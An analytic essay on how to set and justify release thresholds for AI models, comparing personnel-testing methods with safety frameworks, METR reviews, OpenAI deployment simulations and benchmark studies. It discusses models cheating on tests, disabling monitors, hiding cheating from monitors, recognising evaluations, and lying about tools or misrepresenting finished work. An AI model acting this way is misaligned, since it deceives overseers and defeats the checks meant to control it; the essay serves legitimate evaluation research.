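
Averaging the estimates also becomes unreliable. If three judges put the tolerable rate at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the ordinary average is 0.37%, and 90% of that figure comes from the first judge's estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.1%, so the choice of average changes the limit almost fourfold.

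Under the contrasting-groups method, judges could read real session logs from past models, without names or scores, and say which models they would have released. This needs a fair number of both acceptable and unacceptable models, and Gray Swan's cheating test covers only 20 models in total. A few hundred sessions from each model would also usually contain no examples of a rare behaviour. Judges can picture a single incident, so they are better placed to say how bad it would be than how often it would happen, which should be measured.

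### Weighing false passes against false fails

Decision theory separates the harm an error would do from the chance that it happens. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to derive a rule for releasing a model. Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, given its test results. The expected cost of releasing it is p times the cost of a false pass. The expected cost of holding it back is (1 − p) times the cost of a false fail. Release is justified if it has the lower expected cost, or if the two are equal:

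*p × cost of a false pass ≤ (1 − p) × cost of a false fail*

Now let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a false pass gives:

*p ÷ (1 − p) ≤ 1 ÷ L*

The left side is the odds that the model is unsafe. In Kaur's worked example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so L is 100. The odds must then be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%.

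The odds after a test depend on the odds before it:

*odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this test result from an unsafe model divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. Release is therefore justified if the likelihood ratio is no more than 1 ÷ (L × prior odds). If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the result has to be at least 100 times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If nine in ten comparable models have turned out acceptable, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the result only has to be about 11 times as likely to come from an acceptable model.

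Under this rule, an optimistic developer could release a model without testing it. If the developer puts the prior probability that the model is unsafe at 0.5%, the odds are 1 to 199, which already satisfies the rule at L = 100. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the prior odds, or at least be able to challenge them.

A more basic objection is that people disagree about L. Zieky and Perie think that passing a bad airline pilot is clearly worse than failing a good one. For most school exams, they say, reasonable people will disagree about which error is worse, and no evidence can show who is right. AI releases include both kinds of case. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that an overly strict evaluation also does damage, because it keeps useful models from being released and may erode the trust evaluators need when a real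 danger appears.

L also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a false pass would cost the developer $10 million and its users $200 million, while a false fail would cost the developer $20 million in lost sales. Counting only its own losses, the developer has an L of 0.5 and would release a model that was 67% likely to be unsafe. With the users' losses included, L is 10.5 and the limit is about 9%. (Users also lose something when a good model stays on the shelf, which would bring L down again.)

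The dispute over L may matter less than it seems if the test is informative. Suppose an unsafe model cheats in 4% of runs and an acceptable one in 1%, the prior odds are even, and the developer makes 500 independent runs. The rule then gives these limits:

| L | Most runs with cheating that still pass | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.0% |

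Two people whose values of L differ by a factor of 1,000 would disagree only about models that cheated in six to ten of the 500 runs. The definition of "unsafe" has a greater effect. If "unsafe" means cheating in 2% of runs and "acceptable" means cheating in 0.5%, the limit at L = 100 falls from seven runs to two. A panel should probably spend more time on that definition than on L.

When a test is weak, the release decision can depend on L. With 50 runs and the original definitions, finding no cheating would justify release at L = 4 but not at L = 5. A higher L therefore requires a larger test, especially for rare behaviours.

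### How AI developers justify their thresholds

The rule requires the developer to define serious harm and to set the probability of it that they are willing to accept. AI companies have published some definitions of harm, but hardly any probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

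The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. None documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for stating danger thresholds in numbers, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None set a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to bypass them.

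Thresholds for a model's own misconduct were even less developed. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to attach risk acceptance criteria to its misalignment levels, which it called "exploratory and intended for illustration only". OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the right to judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under such a clause, a company could loosen its threshold without deciding that more harm is acceptable.

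These grades measure only what companies wrote down. A company with careful internal procedures but a short published policy would score badly, and a detailed policy could score well even if its threshold were badly placed. The grading also involved judgement, and the graders' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they graded. But the absence of any documented procedure is a serious gap by Kane's test, because an outsider has no reasoning to check.

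Gekker and colleagues, who design cybersecurity evaluations, list three properties that a capability threshold should have. It must be reasonably convenient to measure. It must correspond closely enough to the threat that there is reason to think a model that crosses it makes the harm more likely. And experts should be able to agree from the results on whether the model has crossed it. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to settle the threshold while designing the evaluation, because an argument at that stage does far less damage than one over a finished result.

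The running example is a decision about whether an AI system would help software developers at a power plant or similar site attack their own employer. The proposed threshold is that the system can write malicious code and move through the internal network with a high probability of evading standard security software. General programming skill isn't the critical capability, because the developers already have it. A limit on cheating could meet the same requirements if it specified the scenarios, the definition of cheating and the maximum rate. A verdict such as "low rather than very low" would fail the third requirement, since two experts could read the same results and disagree.

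Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because experts can more easily determine whether a capability threshold has been crossed. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the risk they will accept. Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score suggests that developers need both. The tolerable risk is the performance standard, and the capability level or behaviour rate is the passing score. If a company publishes only the passing score, outsiders can apply it but cannot tell whether it is set at the right level.

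The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) analyse this requirement using the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could miss every case and still be about 99.8% accurate. Before choosing a threshold, a developer therefore has to choose what to measure, how to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and which patients to test on.

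The threshold then depends on how a hospital will use the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups to outperform dermatologists. If the software only supplements visits to a family doctor, a lower standard may be enough. Any comparison with doctors also requires choosing between the average doctor and the best one. If a system does something entirely new, there is no existing practice to compare it with, so the developer has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

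They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across such varied uses, and that the technical standards now being prepared are unlikely to settle the question. Their argument is convincing for a law that covers both medical scanners and school admissions, but it doesn't rule out a common minimum for one narrow use, such as coding agents with access to shared files, where the tasks and harms are much more alike.

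### How much the cutoff decides

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. An AI judge marks each part of the finished work from 1 to 5, and the marks combine into a percentage. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results of 1,463 runs with other cutoffs. The table shows the share of tasks passed across all runs and by two of the models.

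| Cutoff | All runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 51.9% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 40.3% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 7.8% |

The same work passes more than half the time at one cutoff and about one time in 14 at another. Requiring at least a 3 on every part matters much less, since dropping that rule at the 85% cutoff would have let through only five more runs.

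The ranking of the agents hardly changes when the cutoff moves from 75% to 90%, so a buyer who only wants the best agent can largely ignore it. But the cutoff matters to a company deciding whether Opus 5.5 is good enough to work unsupervised, because the model completes six tasks in seven under one cutoff and fewer than one in eight under another.

Huang and colleagues explain that 85% corresponds to an average mark of 4.25, which they describe as better than "good". That is a reasonable performance standard in Kane's sense. But they deliberately assess the work itself rather than users' satisfaction, so we can't infer from their results that users would accept work at 86% and reject it at 84%. Any developer could publish a table like theirs with almost no extra work, so that readers could apply their own cutoffs.

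## The case against a single pass-fail line

On EverydayBench, work that scores 84% fails, while work that scores 86% gets the same pass as work that scores 99%. Moving the cutoff only changes which nearly equal scores it separates. Critics of cutoffs conclude that decision-makers should use the full score, together with other evidence.

A pass-fail line for a behaviour rate has the same problem. Suppose a developer sets a 4% limit on cheating and tests each model in 1,000 independent runs. A model with a true cheating rate of 4.1% will pass nearly half the time by luck. Models that score 0.8% and 3.9% will both pass, although the second cheated almost five times as often.

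### Ranking and banding

An employer can do without a cut score by using top-down selection, which means ranking applicants and offering jobs from the top of the list until all are filled. The case for it depends on validity being linear, meaning that performance rises with test scores in a straight line. In the line used earlier, the predicted rating is 1.0 plus 0.03 times the score, so an extra point adds 0.03 whether it takes an applicant from 60 to 61 or from 94 to 95. Because a higher score always predicts a higher rating, hiring from the top gives the best average performance the test can deliver. The argument fails if the line flattens, as it may in a job that involves lifting 50 pounds, where the ability to lift 200 may add nothing.

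Banding starts from the fact that test scores contain error. The employer works out how far apart two scores must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, then treats all scores within that distance of the top score as equal. The calculation uses the test's standard deviation and its reliability, which measures how consistent people's scores would be if they took the test again:

*standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)*

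*band width = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement*

The √2 is there because both scores contain error. If the standard deviation is 10 and the reliability is 0.90, the standard error of measurement is 3.2 points and the band is 8.8 points wide. With a top score of 95, everyone who scored 87 or more counts as equal. A less reliable test produces a wider band:

| Reliability | Band width | Scores that count as equal to 95 |
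|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.2 | 89 and above |
| 0.90 | 8.8 | 87 and above |
| 0.80 | 12.4 | 83 and above |
| 0.60 | 17.5 | 78 and above |

Within the band, the employer can choose by experience, references or an interview. Banding can also reduce adverse impact when one group's average score is lower. It may reduce performance only slightly. If the 20 best scorers in a band average 92 and the whole band averages 89.5, choosing 20 people at random from the band instead of the top 20 lowers the expected performance rating by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

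Supporters of top-down selection reply that scores aren't equal just because they are too close to separate statistically. On the line above, applicants who scored 95 and 87 have predicted ratings of 3.85 and 3.61. If ratings typically vary by 0.5 around the line, the higher scorer will get the better rating about 63% of the time. An employer with no other information should prefer that person.

Banding is also inconsistent at its edges. The band treats 95 and 87 as equal but separates 87 from 86. If every gap of eight points counted as a tie, 95 would equal 87, 87 would equal 79, and eventually everyone would tie. Some employers use a sliding band, which moves down when they hire the top scorer. Once the applicant with 95 is hired and the next best score is 94, the applicant with 86 enters the band. This softens the edge but still leaves one at every step. Chicago's random draw among firefighter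 applicants who scored 89 or more was in effect one wide, fixed band, and it did not help applicants who scored 88.

### Safety cases

Rankings and bands can help a customer choose between AI models, but a developer can't use them to decide whether to release one. An employer with ten vacancies usually hires ten people, whereas a developer may have to conclude that none of its models is fit for release.

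Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power make this kind of decision with a safety case. Lee and colleagues define it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Each claim in a safety case is a true-or-false statement about the system, the evidence consists of test results and other established facts, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

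Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent will seldom damage other people's files without anyone noticing. It has a cheating test and a monitor that watches the agent at work, and it has measured how much cheating the monitor catches. Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 4% | 6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 90% | 98% |
| Runs with uncaught cheating | 0.40% | 0.12% |

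A 5% limit on the cheating test would pass Model A and fail Model B, although Model B leaves less than a third as much cheating uncaught. In a safety case, the cheating rate is one input, and the developer doesn't base the release decision on any single number. The developer might still set minimum values for some inputs, such as the monitor's catch rate.

The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the monitor catches real cheating as often as it caught cheating in the trials. An agent that hides its cheating well could defeat the test and the monitor together. A written argument at least shows reviewers where to look for this kind of mistake.

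Anthropic built the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report in this way. One of the report's claims is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". The company supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each source alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence if they don't share a flaw. Models that recognise tests could distort several of these sources at once, and Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

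Safety cases for AI also go out of date faster than those for aircraft. Engineers specify what an aircraft should do before they build it, and the safety case largely holds until the design changes. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not know when the supplier changes it. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the case with new test and monitoring results, and want outside bodies to check it.

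### What Anthropic did to its fixed thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, worked more like a set of cut scores. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched each capability level with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level.

The company began loosening this scheme in October 2024. It stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted.

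Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, went much further. It has four capability thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, opportunities for AI systems to commit high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. Crossing a threshold no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards, because Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid". The policy instead recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. For known weapons, the developer should show that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

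In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

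The new version also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development or release as needed if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models. It promises the same if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and its own protection falls short of theirs.

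Ambiguous test results are a good reason to replace lists of safeguards with arguments, but not to make a pause depend on competitors, since a company could still promise to stop whenever it failed to make the argument. Anthropic gives a separate reason for the second change, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

### The acceleration threshold in November 2026

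One of the four thresholds, for automated AI research, includes a number. In February, Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The company revised the policy in July. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the revised test has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

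In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a true figure above two was plausible.

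METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and published its response on 5 November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

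METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. Most of the team thought that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the main benchmark analysis gave a ratio of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

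Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the securities filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a system card dated the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the system card covers a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

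A threshold of two falls well inside METR's range, so the benchmark data could not show which side of it Anthropic was on. The verdict "not yet two" also didn't show how close the company thought it was, so the public would have learned more in August from an estimate with its range. Still, the number was useful because it gave METR a definite statement to dispute and Anthropic a definite point at which to change its public position. The word "expect" in the July test allows a warning before the acceleration has happened, but outsiders are even less able to check a company's expectations than its measurements.

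### Who exercises the judgement

The main objection to replacing a line with an argument is that the interested party decides whether the argument is good enough. Under the February policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors' risks. A company with this much discretion can also drop a whole capability category. Anterola and colleagues note that the previous version said cyberattack capabilities might need a threshold but didn't set its level, and that version 3.0 removed the category without settling the question.

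Outside review only partly answers the objection. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the November assessment, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. In their October review of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

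These are serious limits on METR's power. Its reviewers cannot stop a release, but they have still published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey whose size and wording made it weak evidence about the overall risk.

Defenders of judgement reply that a company can meet a fixed line without meeting its purpose, for instance with a model that cheats 4% of the time on average but every time in one scenario. Companies also usually write their own lines. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels to make compliance easy, but says this would have undermined the policy's intent. A fixed line therefore moves much of the company's discretion to the point when it writes the line.

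It is still better to exercise judgement before testing than after. A developer that sets a limit before testing doesn't yet know which of its models will fail, and if it later relaxes the limit, outsiders can see the change. If it instead makes an open-ended argument after testing, it can give more weight to the favourable evidence. Structured interviews partly solve this problem in hiring, because they set the questions in advance but leave room for judgement. A developer could likewise decide which claims its safety case must establish, and what evidence each one needs, before it sees any results.

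### Hard stops with judgement above them

Many employers already combine pass-fail lines with judgement. In a multiple-hurdle scheme, applicants must pass each stage to reach the next, and the employer weighs the remaining evidence about those who get through. Chicago's firefighter applicants had to pass the written exam before they could take the physical one. In a compensatory scheme, the employer instead adds the scores together, so a strong interview can make up for a weak test. Hurdles suit requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as adequate eyesight in a pilot.

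Each extra hurdle reduces false passes but adds false fails. Suppose three hurdles each pass 90% of capable applicants and 30% of unsuitable ones, and the results are independent. Then 2.7% of the unsuitable applicants clear all three, but only 73% of the capable ones do. An employer may also have to justify each hurdle separately, as the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal*, which is another reason to have few hurdles.

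For an AI release, the hurdles would be hard stops for the worst behaviours, such as disabling a monitor or helping someone make a biological weapon. A safety case would cover the rest. Here is how two invented models would fare after 10,000 runs each:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model disabled its monitor | 0 | 3 |
| Runs with any cheating | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| Result under a single 4% limit on cheating | Fail | Pass |
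| Result under the mixed scheme | Goes to a safety case | Stopped |

The single limit stops the wrong model if disabling a monitor is much worse than ordinary cheating. Under the mixed scheme, Model C's developer could argue that its monitor catches most of the cheating, or offer the model only to users whose files are backed up. Reviewers would then weigh the harm of a false pass against the harm of a false fail. Model D's developer could not offset the three incidents with good results elsewhere, and would have to fix the model and retest it on new scenarios.

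The developer has to define the hard stops before testing and say who, if anyone, may override them. Otherwise it could reclassify the three incidents as ordinary cheating after seeing the results. Anthropic's February policy allows a lot of judgement, but both of its promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing, whereas a hard stop would have to apply regardless.

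## Do AI evaluation results predict behaviour after release?

A hard stop, a 4% limit and a safety case all rest on the assumption that a model will behave in use roughly as it did in testing. Employers check this kind of assumption with a predictive study, which compares applicants' scores with their later performance. The closest AI equivalent is an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then measured how often it did after release.

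### Replaying real conversations

The test material is conversations that users have already had with the previous model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove anything that identifies the user, and cut each one off just after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Freeze the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have an AI grader count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
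5. After the release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The evaluation is what a personnel psychologist would call a work sample test, since the model does part of its future job. Freezing the grader's instructions stops the developer from adjusting them until the forecast looks right. But using the same grader before and after release hides its mistakes. If it overlooks a certain kind of deception, it will do so both times, and the forecast will look accurate. An employer would have the same problem if the supervisor who marked the test later rated the employees.

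The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of unacceptable content, such as harassment, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. The study leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's coding agent.

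For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each behaviour stayed at the previous release's rate. The second was that they would also be more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The third was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. The team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

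### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast rates of behaviours and their rates in use, across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a release. The correlation is on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. Correlations between hiring tests and job performance are rarely much above half that figure. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15.

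The simulation was also good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Both methods covered only 13 cases in which the rate of a kind of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where they predicted no change because no model had failed any of the prompts. The simulation was right five times when the prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

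The registered hypotheses did less well. The first failed because the forecasts' average score was no better than that of the previous release's rates, although the forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The forecasts were more accurate than the challenging-prompt estimates for six of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 4.7%, but the team says this should not count as confirmation because it corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results. The search for new kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4 found none, which is consistent with the third hypothesis.

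Here are six of the behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

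In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues looked for the cause by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the conversations were the same, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software they used to generate the replies and have since replaced it, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether the problem is fixed.

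### Why a correlation of 0.91 added so little

Personnel psychologists would ask about the simulation's incremental validity, which is how much a test improves prediction beyond what the employer already knows. For two predictors, the combined correlation R is given by:

*R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)*

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each predictor with later performance, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of hiring research shows why r₁₂ matters. Adding a work sample test, which had a correlation of 0.54 on its own, to an ability test raised the combined correlation from 0.51 to 0.63. Adding an integrity test, with a correlation of only 0.41, raised it to 0.65. The weaker test added more because it had almost nothing in common with the ability test. (Later research has lowered some of these estimates, but the principle is the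 same.)

Some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and their order changes little from one release to the next, so any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will correlate highly with the rates in use. In the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the simulation's forecasts correlate 0.88 with those rates on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI already knew the rates for the previous release, GPT-5.2, and these correlate 0.87. The two predictors correlate 0.91 with each other, and combining them gives an R of 0.89, only 0.02 higher than GPT-5.2's rates alone.

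Calculator hacking accounts for much of this disappointing result. Without it, the simulation's correlation rises to 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the old rates. Calculator hacking also lowered the simulation's score in the registered test, which gave most weight to common behaviours. In that test, the simulation did much worse than the old rates on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools. Those two differences nearly cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

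Williams and colleagues emphasise that the forecasts beat the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This comparison favours the simulation because the old rate is, by definition, off by at least that factor for every behaviour in the first group, and nobody can identify that group before release. Still, a developer that relies on old rates cannot anticipate any change. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and a developer could reasonably use it to flag such changes even if it improves the average forecast little.

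A threshold applies to one behaviour at a time, so a developer needs to know whether the test can distinguish models by their rates of that behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a version of the method that outsiders could use. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five OpenAI models. Across all behaviours and models, the correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65. When they ranked the five models on each behaviour separately, the average rank correlation was 0.57. The test therefore helps distinguish models, although five is a very small sample. Its errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest.

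### How much room to leave below the limit

A developer with a limit of 100 cases per 100,000 might be tempted to release a model with a forecast of 90. The GPT-5.4 results show how risky that would be. Suppose OpenAI had set a limit for each of the 20 behaviours at some multiple of its forecast:

| Limit | Behaviours that would have exceeded it |
|---|---|
| Equal to the forecast | 12 of 20 |
| 1.5 times the forecast | 9 of 20 |
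| 2 times the forecast | 5 of 20 |
| 3 times the forecast | 3 of 20 |
| 4 times the forecast | 1 of 20 |

Based on this record, a developer should require a forecast of 50 or less to keep the chance of exceeding a limit of 100 to one in four, and 25 or less to keep it to one in 20. Even the wider margin could have missed calculator hacking. With any limit between 6.8 and 35.2, its forecast of 1.7 would have passed, but its real rate would have exceeded the limit. The wider margin also causes false fails. A model with a forecast and a true rate of 40 would have to wait, even though it is below the limit of 100.

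Replaying more conversations would make a wrong simulated rate more precise without correcting it. A developer can learn the size of such errors only by comparing past forecasts with what happened, and should recalculate the margin after every release. GPT-5.4 provides just 20 comparisons, and some of their errors probably share a cause.

OpenAI already uses simulations as evidence for releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison like this is usually more reliable than a forecast of the actual rate, because errors that affect both models partly cancel out. But the forecast for calculator hacking was wrong even about the direction of the change.

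Coding agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots, since they change files and call on outside services. Williams and colleagues use a second AI model to imitate the responses of those tools. When that model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and a record of past responses, a third model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. With them, the simulation looks realistic, which is necessary, but checking results against later behaviour is still the better test.

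### When tests disagree

No one has checked most safety tests this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that pre-release tests often fail to predict how models behave in the real world. It cites a study in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

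One reason for doubt is that safety benchmarks disagree with each other. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five popular benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each into its prompts and its scoring method, then tried all 25 combinations on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scoring methods judged the same answer. These are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

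| Scoring method | Answers judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

With a limit of 30%, these answers would pass under two scoring methods and fail under three. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench counts only those with specific harmful details. A model's unsafe rate generally varied more across scoring methods (a typical spread of 15.5 percentage points) than across prompts (9.9 points). Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive because it covers only 13 models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also found differences of about 5 to 20 points between question formats.

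The highest- and lowest-ranked models kept their places whichever combination Khan and Hadfield-Menell used, but one model in the middle moved across nine of the 13 ranks. Models near a threshold are often in the middle, so the choice of benchmark matters most when the decision is close. The average correlation between benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy, so a developer could more easily defend a common limit for fraud than for privacy.

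If two tests agree strongly, though, the second adds little. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, using up to 192 models. Two of the benchmarks, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had strong negative correlations with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests, so a model could improve its average safety score by refusing more of everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues want evaluators to check whether a new benchmark measures anything the existing ones miss, which is close to asking about incremental validity. But a benchmark can measure something new and still fail to predict behaviour after release. They say research on this kind of prediction has barely begun.

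### Agents that behave differently in company

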